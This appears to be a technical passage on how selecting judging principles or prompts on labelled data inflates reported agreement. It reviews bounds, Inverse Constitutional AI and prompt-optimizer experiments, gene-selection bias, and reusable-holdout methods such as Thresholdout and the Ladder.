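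The bound holds only if the pool is fixed before anyone looks at the labels, and many pipelines violate this condition. If a language model proposed the 100 principles after reading the same 500 pairs, the pool depends on the labels, and K = 100 undercounts the principles that could have ended up in it.

### Do short principles have room to overfit?

One reply to these worries is that a principle is a short piece of ordinary English, and ten words can store far fewer of a data set's quirks than a neural network's billions of parameters can. A language model is also more likely to propose a sensible principle than an arbitrary one.

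PAC-Bayes theory makes this argument precise. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) The union bound in effect divides the failure probability equally among the K candidates. A PAC-Bayes bound divides it unequally, according to a prior, which is a probability assigned to each candidate before anyone sees the data. Candidates with a high prior probability get a tighter guarantee. Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*, applied this to prompts by using a language model as the prior. For a prompt θ with prior probability P(θ), the true error exceeds the measured error by at most

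√((ln(1/P(θ)) + ln(n/δ) + 2) / (2n − 1))

The term ln(1/P(θ)) measures how improbable the prompt is under the prior, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). It is larger for odd strings of words than for ordinary phrases. Because the prior gives some probability to every possible text, the bound holds even if someone wrote the prompt after studying the labels.

Akinwande and colleagues tested the idea on image classifiers that match pictures to text descriptions. For handwritten prompts on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, the error was 24.3% on the training images and 25.6% on the test images. The PAC-Bayes bound was 31.9%, compared with 44.8% for a bound that treats all prompts as equally likely. They also randomly changed some of the training labels in another data set, CIFAR-10, and searched for prompts word by word. Training accuracy fell along with test accuracy, so the search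 could not find prompts that fitted the false labels.

These results support the reply, but they come from large data sets. When Akinwande and colleagues used only 200 CIFAR-10 images, 20 for each of the ten classes, the prompts they found had an error of 2.0% on those images and 13.8% on the test set. The bound was 63.4%. Word-by-word search is a more aggressive method than asking a language model for principles, but 200 labels are more than the 65 pairs that Findeis and colleagues used on AlpacaEval.

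Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, looked for tighter bounds with a few hundred examples. They had a language model detect hate speech in online comments, and lowered the cost of relevant prompts by conditioning the prior on a description of the task. This reduced the cost of "Does this input contain hate speech?" from 39.6 to 26.9 nats. The tightest bound was for the prompt "Is this hate speech?", which cost 17.4 nats:

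| Prompt | Cost | Training error | Test error | Bound on the true error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Is this hate speech?" | 17.4 nats | 13.1% | 11.2% | 46.8% |
| A long definition, optimized for accuracy | 83.3 nats | 8.7% | 14.1% | Over 100% |

The long prompt had lower training error but higher test error, as the theory suggests, although the confidence intervals for the test errors overlap. Even the best bound was about four times the actual error.

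The formula gives mixed results for judging principles. With 500 pairs and δ = 0.05, a principle that takes 17.4 nats to encode has a margin of 17 points, almost twice the 9 points for a choice from 100 principles fixed in advance. The margin is larger because the developers can write the principle after seeing the labels. A list of thirty principles at 20 nats each would take 600 nats, which gives a margin of 78 points and guarantees practically nothing.

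The reply also rests on the mistaken assumption that sensible principles are safe. In the wine stain example, one principle favours concision and the other favours detailed steps, and a language model would readily propose either. A prior that favours sensible wording doesn't help choose between them, and with 20 pairs, noise may well determine which one is selected.

### The information price of a choice

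In *The Price of Choosing Examples*, Li and Long (2026) measure selection directly, by how much the developers' choice depends on the data used for scoring. They call this the selection capacity, κ. It is zero if the choice ignores the data. For scores between 0 and 1 on k examples, the average overstatement is at most

√(κ / 2k)

A choice from a fixed menu of M candidates carries at most ln M nats of information about the questions used to score them. Li and Long's main example is a menu of 64 recipes for prompts that sort banking questions by topic, made by combining four instruction templates, four ways to retrieve examples and four layouts. The limit is then ln 64, or 4.16 nats. With 64 scored questions, the average overstatement is at most 18.0 points, and the margin for a 95% guarantee on a single choice is 23.6 points.

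When Li and Long ran the selection many times with two language models, the average overstatement was only 2.3 points for one and 2.8 for the other. They give two reasons why it was below the bound. The 64 recipes tended to fail on the same questions, so they offered fewer independent chances of a lucky score, and they varied widely in quality, with error rates from 9% to 37% for one of the models. In simulations with equally good candidates and independent errors, the average overstatement reached 48–86% of the bound. Li and Long also prove that the bound cannot be improved in general, because its constant is exact for large pools of such candidates.

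Pools of judging principles probably fall between these cases. Many principles restate the same idea, which makes the pool effectively smaller. But pipelines that remove near-duplicates before scoring leave candidates closer to independent, and a pool of mostly mediocre principles has few real differences in quality to outweigh the noise.

Developers can merge similar principles by their wording without having to correct for it, because that step ignores the scoring data. Shortlisting principles by their agreement does require a correction, even if the final choice among them uses some other rule. Li and Long simulated a filter that left only the winner on the shortlist, then calculated the guarantee as if there had been no other candidates. The supposed 95% guarantee held in 57% of trials when the original pool had 64 candidates, and in 0.025% when it had 1,024. To correct an agreement figure,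 developers therefore need to count the whole candidate pool, including the principles they dropped.

Measured scores are most misleading when developers also choose which examples to report. Li and Long prove that if a pipeline can freely choose its scored examples from a large enough pool, it can reduce the measured error of even a mediocre prompt to zero, and no useful correction exists. *OpenRubrics* does something similar when it keeps only the pairs the judge got right.

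### The precedent of gene selection

Cancer researchers had this problem about two decades before anyone selected judging principles by agreement. They had measurements of thousands of genes but only a few dozen tissue samples, and wanted a small set of genes that could tell one type of tissue from another. Several groups reported that rules based on two or three genes made almost no errors.

Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, traced much of this success to the order of the steps. The researchers had chosen the genes using all the samples before applying cross-validation, which repeatedly sets aside some samples, trains a rule on the others and tests it on those set aside. Every test sample had therefore helped to choose the genes. Ambroise and McLachlan repeated the gene selection in each round of cross-validation,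 using only the samples not set aside. For colon tissue, the lowest error had been 6.5% with three genes, but the corrected estimate was about 15%. For two types of leukemia, the error rose from zero to about 5%.

They also shuffled the labels of the 62 colon samples, so that none of the 2,000 genes could carry any information about them. Selecting genes before cross-validating gave an average error close to zero with 128 genes and about 10% with eight. When they selected genes within the cross-validation instead, the estimates were between 40% and 45%, as one would expect from meaningless labels. The prompts that Akinwande and colleagues searched for could not fit random labels, but their experiments had far more examples for each thing they could adjust.

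A milder bias can arise when researchers use only the training samples to produce several sets of genes but then pick the set that does best on the validation samples, a mistake that *Very Important Pool (VIP) genes* distinguishes from the one above. The corresponding mistake with constitutions is to write several from training labels, choose the one that scores highest on a second set of labels, and report that score.

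Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, found the same kind of bias in ordinary machine learning, where there was far less to select. They tuned two settings of a classifier on all the data before cross-validating it. The error rates were too low on all thirteen of their benchmarks, by between 0.02 and 1.19 percentage points. In many cases the bias was similar to the typical difference between competing algorithms, so it could change which algorithm appeared best.

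Selection can also make the chosen model worse. In a simulation with 64 training examples, Cawley and Talbot tuned a more flexible classifier step by step. Its cross-validation error kept falling, but after 30 to 40 steps its true error began to rise, because further tuning only fitted the quirks of the sample.

Writing a constitution usually involves more choices than two settings and fewer than thousands of genes, but the order of the steps matters in the same way. If developers propose and filter principles on all 648 AlpacaEval pairs, they cannot get a fair test by splitting those pairs afterwards. To cross-validate properly, they would have to propose, revise and select principles again in every round, using only the labels not held back for testing. Each round may produce a different constitution, so the result measures how well the procedure works rather than the quality of any one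 constitution.

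## Measured gaps between selection data and fresh data

To measure optimism, researchers have to score the same finished list of principles on both the selection set and fresh pairs. Few papers on judging principles publish both scores. Clifford and colleagues do, and the gap they found depended heavily on how the principles were applied. When each pair was decided by a majority vote across the selected principles, agreement with the preference labels was 8.8 points lower on fresh pairs than on the selection set. When a language-model judge applied the same principles, it was only 1.9 points lower. Hu and Tang measured how the gap shrinks as the selection set grows, but they studied task instructions rather than principles for judging responses.

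### Inverse Constitutional AI on held-out pairs

Findeis and colleagues tested constitutions on 65 unseen AlpacaEval pairs, giving each pair the label that most of its annotators chose and breaking ties at random. With a constitution, GPT-4o agreed with 68.5% of these labels on average over six random seeds, with results ranging from 63.1% to 72.3%. These are fair estimates for new pairs, but the paper does not report the constitutions' agreement on the 65 training pairs, so readers cannot calculate the optimism.

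The range probably understates the uncertainty. Without a constitution, GPT-4o's agreement had a standard deviation of only 1.2 points across the six seeds. If each run had used 65 new test pairs, sampling error alone should have produced a standard deviation of about 5 points. The six runs therefore seem to have shared most of their test pairs, and a different set could have raised or lowered all six results together by several points.

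Findeis and colleagues also repeated their reversed-label experiment on all 648 pairs, with 324 for training and 324 for testing. Average test agreement was 61.5%, down from 66.4% with 65 training pairs. The drop probably came from a harder test set, not from the extra training data. A judge that simply reversed its usual verdicts would have matched about 66% of the labels in the larger test set, compared with about 73% in the smaller one. The standard deviation between seeds fell from 7.7 points to 1.3.

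Training agreement may still have been informative. When Findeis and colleagues reran the reversed-label constitution with the highest training agreement on the test pairs, GPT-4o matched 70.0% of the labels, compared with an average of 66.4% for all six constitutions. But on 65 pairs, that is a difference of only two or three labels.

### One list of principles, five executors

Clifford and colleagues ran Inverse Constitutional AI on AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena and PRISM with six language models, giving 18 combinations. AlpacaEval had 520 training pairs and 128 test pairs, and the other two datasets each had 800 training pairs and 400 test pairs. In each combination, a model proposed 400 principles, clustering reduced them to 100, and a greedy search chose 30.

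The search starts with an empty list. At each step it tries adding each remaining principle in turn, counts how many training labels a majority vote would then match, and keeps the best addition. To build a list of 30 from a pool of 100, it compares 2,565 lists.

Clifford and colleagues then gave the same 30 principles to five executors. Besides the judge and the majority vote, they tried a priority vote, which follows whichever applicable principle had the highest training agreement. The remaining two executors, a single decision tree and an ensemble of trees called LightGBM, learned from the training pairs how to combine the votes. The averages over the 18 combinations were:

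| Executor | Agreement on training pairs | Agreement on test pairs | Optimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge | 66.4% | 64.5% | 1.9 points |
| Majority vote | 69.5% | 60.7% | 8.8 points |
| Priority vote | 65.2% | 60.1% | 5.1 points |
| LightGBM | 68.8% | 61.3% | 7.5 points |
| Decision tree | 63.2% | 58.0% | 5.2 points |

The majority vote did worse on test pairs in all 18 combinations, by 4.4 to 13.3 points. The judge did slightly better on test pairs in three of them. All the executors decided the same pairs, so harder test pairs cannot explain the majority vote's large gap, because they would have lowered the judge's agreement too.

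Majority voting beats the judge by 3.1 points in the training results, but the judge is 3.8 points better on fresh pairs. A developer who had only the training results would therefore choose the wrong executor.

The majority vote probably has the largest gap because the greedy search chose principles to improve it. The search did not use the judge, which can also disregard a principle that makes little sense for a particular pair and rely on preferences it learned in training. The judge's small gap is therefore weaker evidence for the principles than it seems. A judge that ignored the principles would show no optimism, because the selection labels could not affect its verdicts. Clifford and colleagues did not run their judges without a constitution, so their results do not show how much of the 64.5% came from the principles. In the AlpacaEval experiments by Findeis and colleagues, GPT-4o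 agreed with the original labels more often without a constitution than with one.

#### Greedy search and simple ranking

Clifford and colleagues also compared the greedy search with the original ranking by correct votes minus incorrect votes. Under majority voting, the lists from the greedy search matched 70.5% of training labels, against 66.8% for the lists from simple ranking. On test pairs the order reversed, with 61.5% for greedy search and 62.7% for ranking. (The greedy figures differ slightly from those in the table above, apparently because this comparison leaves out the two GPT-5.4 models.)

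The harder search thus raised training agreement by 3.7 points without improving test agreement, and the gap between the two grew from 4.1 to 9.0 points. The 1.2-point drop in test agreement is too small to show that greedy search did harm. Clifford and colleagues suggest that it may slightly overfit, but they prefer it because ranking tends to pick several versions of one idea, while greedy search looks for principles that correct each other's mistakes. That is a reasonable ground for using it, as long as nobody reports the training score as the result.

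With judge execution, the search method made almost no difference. The judge matched 66.9% of training labels and 64.5% of test labels with the greedy lists, and 66.7% and 64.1% with the ranked lists.

#### Principles that cover almost nothing

The individual principles lost more agreement than the lists did. Averaged over the 18 combinations, a selected principle agreed with 71.5% of the training labels where it applied and 59.6% of the test labels, a drop of 11.9 points. This average gives a principle that applies to two pairs the same weight as one that applies to four hundred, so the narrowest principles strongly affect it.

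The most extreme case was the AlpacaEval run with DeepSeek v3.1, in which the median principle applied to only about two training pairs. The 30 selected principles averaged 88.0% agreement on training pairs and 59.4% on test pairs, and at least half applied to none of the 128 test pairs. Agreement under majority voting fell from 70.0% to 61.7%. The judge's agreement rose from 67.3% to 68.0%, so most of the list could be useless on new pairs without visibly affecting the judge.

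Greedy search can favor such principles because one that applies to only two pairs and matches both labels can correct a close vote on those pairs without affecting the other 518. The original algorithm's 10% coverage minimum would have removed most of the principles on this list.

### How ICAI+ narrowed the gap

Clifford and colleagues designed a variant of Inverse Constitutional AI, called ICAI+, to produce principles that are broader and less ambiguous. It tests each candidate on up to 100 labelled training pairs:

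1. It drops a candidate early if the candidate applies to too few pairs (2% or 4%, depending on the setting), or if its agreement is below a minimum, usually 55%, after more than four votes.
2. If agreement is only moderate, usually between 55% and 65%, a language model sees some pairs that the principle got right and some that it got wrong. The model writes a more precise version, which joins the pool for testing.
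3. The procedure continues until 50 principles have passed. The greedy search then chooses 30 of them on the full training set, as before.

The rewritten principles often contain exceptions. One favours specific details about features "except when the prompt requests brevity or a simplified format".

| Average over 18 combinations | Original method | ICAI+ |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of a selected principle in training | 14% | 51% |
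| Agreement of a selected principle, training / test | 71.5% / 59.6% | 65.9% / 62.4% |
| Agreement of the majority vote, training / test | 69.5% / 60.7% | 70.2% / 64.6% |
| Agreement of the judge, training / test | 66.4% / 64.5% | 67.2% / 65.5% |

The ICAI+ principles have lower agreement than the original ones on training pairs but perform better on test pairs. Broad principles rarely reach 80% or 90% agreement because they apply to hundreds of pairs, but this also makes their scores much more reliable.

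The optimism of the majority vote fell from 8.8 to 5.6 points, almost entirely because agreement on test pairs rose. Greedy search also had less room to overfit. Its training advantage over simple ranking shrank from 3.7 to 1.4 points, and the two methods were nearly equal on test pairs, at 65.8% and 65.9%. For the judge, ICAI+ added about one point of test agreement, well within the error bars.

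ICAI+ uses the training labels more than the original method does, because it also revises principles with them, yet it shows a smaller gap between selection data and fresh data. The number of times a pipeline uses the labels is therefore a poor guide to how much it overfits. The kind of decision made with the labels, and the number of pairs it is based on, seem to matter more.

It is unclear which part of ICAI+ made the gap smaller, because the early filter, the rewriting and the smaller pool all changed together. With 50 candidates instead of 100, the greedy search compares 1,065 lists instead of 2,565, which should reduce optimism by itself. Clifford and colleagues tested the rewriting separately by drawing 12 rewritten principles and 12 that had passed the filter in their original wording, then comparing ten-principle majority votes from each group. The rewritten principles matched the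 labels significantly more often. This supports rewriting as a way to improve agreement, but doesn't show how much it contributed to the smaller gap.

### Instructions selected on 16 to 256 questions

Hu and Tang had language models rewrite their own instructions for three tasks: sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77) and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). In each round, or generation, the model was given four of its mistakes and wrote four new versions of its instruction. Each version was scored on a selection set, and the best one replaced the current instruction if it scored higher, a rule called greedy acceptance. The selection set stayed the same for up to 20 generations.

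These are instructions for doing a task, and the questions have known right answers, so the size of the results may not carry over to judging principles and preference labels. The selection step is the same, however. The experiment also took the mistakes shown to the model from a separate pool of 256 questions, so the selection set affected the scoring but not the proposals. The studies of principles do not control for this.

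Hu and Tang fixed their hypotheses before the main runs. They ran each setting eight times with 16, 64 and 256 selection questions, and measured the true accuracy of the final instruction on 600 other questions:

| Model and task | Optimism with 16 questions | With 64 | With 256 | True gain with 16 questions | True gain with 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, TREC | 17.3 points | 8.0 | 1.4 | 13.7 points | 24.2 |
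| Qwen2.5-7B, TREC | 16.6 points | 5.4 | 1.3 | 14.0 points | 20.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Banking77 | 13.2 points | 5.3 | 2.7 | −0.6 points | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 19.6 points | 12.2 | 4.9 | 1.5 points | 3.1 |

Using 16 times as many questions reduces the standard error of a score to a quarter. Optimism fell to a quarter or less in every row, from 13–20 points to 1–5. On Banking77 with 16 questions, the score on the selection set rose by 12.5 points while true accuracy did not improve.

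The error built up over several decisions. With 16 questions, the measured benefit of changes accepted in the first generation exceeded their true benefit by 9.1 points on average. For changes accepted after an earlier accepted change, the average gap was 5.2 points. After more than ten generations, the current instruction's score was 13.6 points too high, after subtracting the starting instruction's error on the same questions. Hu and Tang suggest that this inflation partly limits itself, because an instruction that scored well by luck is harder for the next rewrite to beat. This blocks many harmful changes and perhaps some useful ones.

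#### Stricter rules for accepting a change

An obvious remedy is to demand stronger evidence before adopting a new instruction. Hu and Tang tested three such rules in their main study:

- McNemar's test accepts a change only if the new instruction wins significantly more often on the questions where the two instructions differ in success.
- Select-then-confirm picks the best version on half of the selection set, and requires it to win again on the other half.
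- A Bayesian rule shrinks the measured gains, using an earlier pilot study to estimate how often rewrites really help.

None of them reliably beat greedy acceptance over complete runs. With 16 questions, the Bayesian rule ended an average of 2.1 points below greedy acceptance and select-then-confirm ended 1.6 points below, but neither difference was statistically significant. McNemar's test lost 7.4 and 12.3 points on the two TREC settings. It accepted only three changes in 16 runs, so it missed large improvements.

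When Hu and Tang examined decisions one at a time on fresh questions, the Bayesian rule improved true accuracy by 0.77 points per decision compared with greedy acceptance, mainly because it accepted fewer changes. In complete runs on a reused selection set, later changes had to beat the high score of a lucky earlier choice, which may already have ruled out many of the changes the Bayesian rule would reject.

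Drawing fresh questions in every generation did not help in Hu and Tang's one small test. With fresh questions, the loop accepted 33 changes over three runs instead of 16, and the final gain was 14.4 points instead of 21.3. Most rewrites after the first were harmful, and each new draw gave them another chance to be accepted by luck.

#### Two prompt optimizers

Hu and Tang found the same inflation in two existing programs that improve prompts automatically. GEPA has a model reflect on failures and rewrite the prompt, then returns the version with the best validation score. With 16 validation questions, those scores implied a gain of 38.8 points on TREC, when the true gain was 19.2. On Banking77 they implied 18.8 points for a true gain of 1.2. With 256 questions, implied and true gains differed by at most 3 points. (These are the scores that GEPA uses internally to select prompts. GEPA's developers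 report their results on separate test sets.)

GEPA's true gains did not grow with the validation set, because smaller sets let it try many more prompts with the same compute. In longer runs, it accumulated 91 candidate prompts with 16 validation questions and nine with 256, and the true gains on TREC were 18.5 and 19.0 points, respectively.

MIPROv2 gives a cleaner comparison because it proposes a fixed set of instructions and then searches among them, so the two validation sizes had almost the same candidates. On TREC, increasing the validation set from 16 to 256 questions raised the true gain from 5.8 points to 11.4 and reduced the overstatement from 5.5 points to 0.7. On Banking77 with 16 questions, the prompts MIPROv2 selected appeared to gain 5 points in validation but were actually 1.6 points worse than the original.

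A small set of unused questions is enough to remove the average bias. Hu and Tang scored the first and current instructions on 64 questions not used in selection. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the budget for a loop with 16 selection questions. The typical error of the reported gain fell from 15.5 to 5.7 points. The remaining error is still about as large as the average true gain in those runs, so 64 questions are too few to measure a modest improvement, though enough to detect a badly inflated result.

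### Better agreement despite an inflated score

Optimism inflates the reported score, but a selected list can still be much better than the alternatives. On TREC, about half of the improvement implied by GEPA's 16 validation questions was real, and that was still a large gain of 19 points. Findeis and colleagues found that the same can happen with judging principles when they compared selected constitutions with random ones on reversed labels.

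Elganayni, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide another example, outside preference data, in *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization*. They improved prompts for answering Swiss law exam questions over six rounds, each time keeping the prompt whose answers received the highest average score from a language-model judge on 240 questions. On 2,541 unseen questions, the selected prompts beat the original prompt by 2.8 to 6.7 points across four models and two judges. Scores from the other judge, which was not used for selection, also rose by 1.0 to 12.1 points. The paper doesn't report scores on the 240 selection questions, so the gap between selection and fresh data is unknown, but the selected prompts clearly improved these judges' scores on new questions.

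Selection helps most when the candidates differ widely in quality and the starting point is poor. Hu and Tang also started their loop from an already competent instruction, using the newer model Qwen3.5-4B. With 16 selection questions, the reported gains were 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, while true accuracy changed by −1.5 and 0.2 points. With 256 questions, the reported gains were 6.0 and 3.6 points, and the true gains were 4.6 and 2.0.

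Judging principles may often be in this position, since language models already agree with many preference labels without a constitution. A reported improvement of a few points on the selection set could then come entirely from choosing principles that happen to fit that set.

### What drives the gap

The evidence is strongest for the executor and the search method. Clifford and colleagues compared executors on the same principles and pairs, and greedy search with ranking on the same pools. In both comparisons, the gap was largest where the selection procedure directly maximized the score they then measured.

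More selection data also reduces the gap, as the MIPROv2 comparison shows with nearly fixed candidates. For judging principles, though, the size of the data set can overstate how much each principle has been tested, because a principle that applies to 1% of 800 pairs is tested on only eight. In the experiments by Clifford and colleagues, the average gap for majority voting was 7.2 points on AlpacaEval, with 520 training pairs, and almost 10 points on Chatbot Arena and PRISM, with 800 each. The three data sets differ in many ways, so this does not show that extra pairs widened the gap.

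Low coverage is therefore a likely cause of much of the gap, and the ICAI+ result is consistent with this. But none of these experiments varied coverage alone. A direct test would apply different coverage minimums to the same pool of principles and change nothing else. The experiments didn't isolate the effect of pool size either. ICAI+ halved the pool but also changed its contents, and GEPA produced more candidates when it had fewer validation questions.

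The studies of principles also do not separate the effects of proposing principles and selecting them. In Inverse Constitutional AI, the model writes principles from labeled training pairs, so even a random 30 of the 100 candidates might agree with those labels more often than with fresh ones. Researchers could measure this by scoring random lists of candidates on both training and fresh data. They could also propose principles from one set of pairs, select them on a second and test them on a third, much as Hu and Tang kept the mistakes shown to the model separate from the questions used for scoring.

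## Reusing the same labels many times, and the reusable holdout

Held-out pairs are no longer fresh once developers act on a result from them. Suppose a team tests a constitution on 1,000 held-out pairs, finds 62% agreement, drops two principles, rewrites a third and tests the new version on the same pairs. The new version depends on the held-out labels through the first score, even if nobody on the team has read any of the pairs. This is adaptive reuse, which means reusing a data set to test something that earlier results on it helped shape. Adaptive data analysis is the study of how much this distorts results and how to limit the distortion.

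### Why it matters that later tests depend on earlier ones

If developers write ten constitutions before seeing any scores, they have ten chances to get a high score by luck. With 1,000 pairs and 95% confidence, the bound for a fixed pool places all ten scores within 5.5 percentage points of their true values.

That calculation fails if each constitution depends on the scores of earlier ones. Hardt and Recht picture the process as a tree. A score on 1,000 pairs can take 1,001 values, and the developers could respond to each value with a different second constitution. Each of those also has 1,001 possible scores, so there are about 10²⁷ constitutions that they might test as their tenth. They test only one, but the labels determine which, so the bound has to cover them all, and this raises the margin from 5.5 points to 18.

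In general, the margin grows with √(log k) for k tests fixed in advance and with √k for k adaptive tests. The tree exaggerates how real developers behave, since few would react differently to 61.2% and 61.3%. But even a very simple procedure can produce growth with √k.

### The majority-vote attack

Suppose we test 400 principles unrelated to people's preferences on the same 1,000 labelled pairs, keep those that agree with the labels more than half the time, and judge each pair by their majority vote. The vote agrees with about 64% of those labels but only 50% of the labels on new pairs.

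The size of the effect follows from two steps. First, the score of a random principle on n pairs has a standard error of 1/(2√n), or 1.6 points here. Keeping only scores above 50% leaves the upper half of a bell curve, whose average lies √(2/π), or 0.80, standard errors above the middle. A kept principle therefore matches any given label with probability

p = ½ + √(2/π) / (2√n) ≈ 51.3%

Second, m kept principles cast m independent votes on each pair. The number of correct votes has mean mp and standard deviation of about √m/2, so the majority is right with probability

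Φ((mp − m/2) / (√m/2)) = Φ(√(2m/πn))

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal draw falls below x. About half of the 400 principles survive, and m = 200 gives Φ(0.36), or 64%. The developers can also reverse the rejected principles instead of dropping them, because a principle that matches 480 labels out of 1,000 matches 520 when reversed. All 400 then vote, and agreement rises to Φ(0.50), or 69%. With 5,000 pairs it would still be 59%.

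Only the final vote is adaptive, since the developers could have fixed all 400 principles in advance. A team that counted 401 candidates and applied the bound for a fixed pool would allow for an error of 7 points, but the actual error is 14 or 19. This error arises even though the team learns only whether each principle scored above 50%.

Hardt and Recht call the procedure "overfitting by ensembling" because it resembles the common practice of combining several decent predictors into a better one. It also resembles a constitution applied by majority vote.

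### How much data k tests need

By Hoeffding's inequality, 738 pairs are enough to measure one principle's agreement to within 5 points with 95% confidence. A single set of 1,659 pairs is enough for 100 principles fixed in advance. If the tests are adaptive, the safe and simple solution is to use a new set of pairs for each test, which takes 100 × 1,659, or about 166,000 pairs.

| How the developers test | Growth of the data needed for k tests |
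|---|---|
| All tests fixed in advance | log k |
| Adaptive tests with exact scores from one data set | k |
| Adaptive tests with a new split for each | k |
| Adaptive tests with noise added to the scores | about √k |

The noise in the last row makes every answer less accurate, but it helps because it hides accidental features of the data that later principles could overfit to.

### Differential privacy

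The theory behind the added noise was designed to protect people whose records are in a database. A randomized procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two data sets S and S′ that differ in one record, and for any set O of possible outputs,

P(A(S) ∈ O) ≤ e^ε × P(A(S′) ∈ O) + δ

When ε and δ are small, replacing one record barely changes the chance of any output, so the output reveals almost nothing about any one person.

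The same property limits overfitting. If developers choose a principle using only private answers about the labelled pairs, they would have been almost as likely to choose it with a fresh pair in place of any one of those pairs. The principle therefore cannot match the labelled pairs much more often than it matches fresh ones. With δ = 0 and ε = 0.05, a principle that matches 50% of fresh labels will on average match at most 52.6% of the labels in the data.

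Adding noise to the scores is enough to make them private. Replacing one pair changes agreement on n pairs by at most 1/n, so noise of scale σ from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric with a sharp peak at zero, gives ε = 1/(σn). With 1,000 pairs and σ of about 2 percentage points, ε is about 0.05.

Developers may use private answers however they like to choose their next principle, because nothing they do with those answers can make them less private. The privacy losses of separate answers add up to at most kε for k answers, and for small ε the total grows roughly as √k × ε. If the noise is about as large as the tolerated error τ, the total loss is about √k/(τn). Keeping it below τ takes about √k/τ² pairs, ignoring constants and logarithms, which explains the √k in the table.

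### Thresholdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, turned this idea into a reusable holdout, a procedure that limits what each query reveals about held-out data so that developers can query the data many times. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, uses a training set that the developers may study freely and a holdout set that they never see. It works as follows:

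1. Choose a threshold T, a noise scale σ and a budget B. Add Laplace noise of scale 2σ to the threshold.
2. When a query arrives, such as "how often does this principle agree with the labels?", refuse to answer if the budget is used up.
3. Otherwise, calculate the agreement on both sets, and add new noise of scale 4σ to the threshold for this query only.
4. If the two results differ by no more than the noisy threshold, return the training result.
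5. If they differ by more, return the holdout result plus noise of scale σ. Then reduce the budget by one and draw new noise for step 1.

The noise in the threshold is necessary because the point where the answers switch from one set to the other would otherwise reveal the holdout result.

Here is an invented run with T = 4 points, σ = 0.5 points and a budget of 2:

| Principle favours | Training agreement | Holdout agreement | Noisy threshold | Answer | Budget left |
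|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The more concise response | 58.0% | 56.5% | 3.7 points | 58.0% | 2 |
| More specific hashtags | 66.0% | 51.0% | 5.4 points | 50.6% | 1 |
| More detailed actionable steps | 61.0% | 57.2% | 4.4 points | 61.0% | 1 |

The developers use one unit of budget to learn that the hashtag principle had only fitted the training pairs. The other two queries use no budget, because the developers learn only that the training result was roughly right. The error can still be sizeable. The third answer is 3.8 points above the holdout result, and an answer can differ from the holdout result by about T without triggering a correction.

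Dwork and colleagues tested the algorithm on data with random labels. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random attributes. A simulated analyst kept attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was at least one standard deviation from zero in each. The analyst then built a classifier from a simple vote of 500 of these attributes. With an ordinary holdout set, the reported accuracy was over 63%, although no classifier could do better than 50%.

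The reasoning behind the majority-vote attack predicts this number. If the kept attributes beat chance by an average of c standard errors, the vote scores Φ(c√(m/n)). A cutoff of one standard deviation gives c of about 1.53, so the vote scores 63% when m = 500 and n = 10,000.

When the analyst used Thresholdout to check the correlations, the classifier showed essentially no overfitting to the holdout set, and the reported accuracy was correct to within the threshold of 4 points. In a second experiment, 20 of the attributes had a weak but real correlation with the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier. Both experiments used less noise than the proof requires, so the theorem does not guarantee these results.

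### The Ladder

A leaderboard can reveal even less, because its users mainly want to know the best score so far. In *The Ladder* (2015), Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt used this idea to design a leaderboard mechanism for machine learning competitions. A participant receives a new, rounded score only if the submitted model beats the previous best by a set margin. Otherwise the leaderboard shows the old best score.

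This defeats the majority-vote attack because few random submissions beat the best earlier score. Among 400 random principles tested one after another, only about seven will do so, and the attacker gets useful information about those seven instead of all 400. A vote among the seven would agree with about 55% of 1,000 labels, roughly the same as the luckiest single principle. *The Ladder* also reports a simulated attack on a leaderboard with 4,000 labels. The error in the Ladder's score was no larger than luck alone would give the best of the random submissions, even though the attack had been adapted to work better against the Ladder.

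*Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) notes that the Ladder's proven error bound shrinks slowly as data is added, so guaranteeing an error of at most one percentage point takes a million examples. Fewer may be enough, because no known attack causes an error as large as the bound. A participant can also defeat the mechanism by opening a new account for every submission, since each account starts without a previous best score.

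Another attack uses the scores that the Ladder does release. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes an attacker who notes which feature caused each jump in the score and collects those features. In a test on scrambled outcomes, all ten features the attacker collected matched the leaderboard data by chance.

In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) replace the Ladder's scores with a single bit showing whether the new model beat the best so far. Suppose this version allows T tests and stops after a fixed number of improvements. The first model always counts as an improvement, so the first j improvements can occur in at most C(T − 1, j − 1) patterns. Each pattern leads to one model, so the bound for a fixed pool applies with this number in place of K. With 50 tests, 5,000 examples and at most seven improvements, the margin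 is 2.4 points for the first improvement and 4.7 for the seventh.

Bertran and colleagues had AI agents develop models for eight tasks, one of which was to train a reward model on human preferences, with 5,000 pairs for validation. On separate holdout data for all eight tasks, agents that received only one bit of feedback per test matched or slightly outperformed agents that saw full scores. The agents mostly chose between quite different strategies, and one bit is enough to show which of two such strategies is better.

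### Limits on any mechanism

Dwork and colleagues summarize two results, by Hardt and Ullman and by Steinke and Ullman, that limit how often a dataset can be reused adaptively. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can accurately answer more than about n² adaptive queries from n examples if the person asking knows the true distribution and is trying to cause an error. Answering k queries therefore takes at least about √k examples, so in general no efficient algorithm can improve on the growth rate of the noise-adding methods.

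Thresholdout and the Ladder avoid this limit by solving an easier problem. Thresholdout can handle a number of queries exponential in n, as long as fewer than about n² of them overfit the training set. The Ladder does not estimate the quality of submissions that fail to improve on the best score so far. The hardness results also assume a hostile analyst who knows the distribution perfectly, whereas developers test principles because they don't know it.

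### Leaderboards with more than one score

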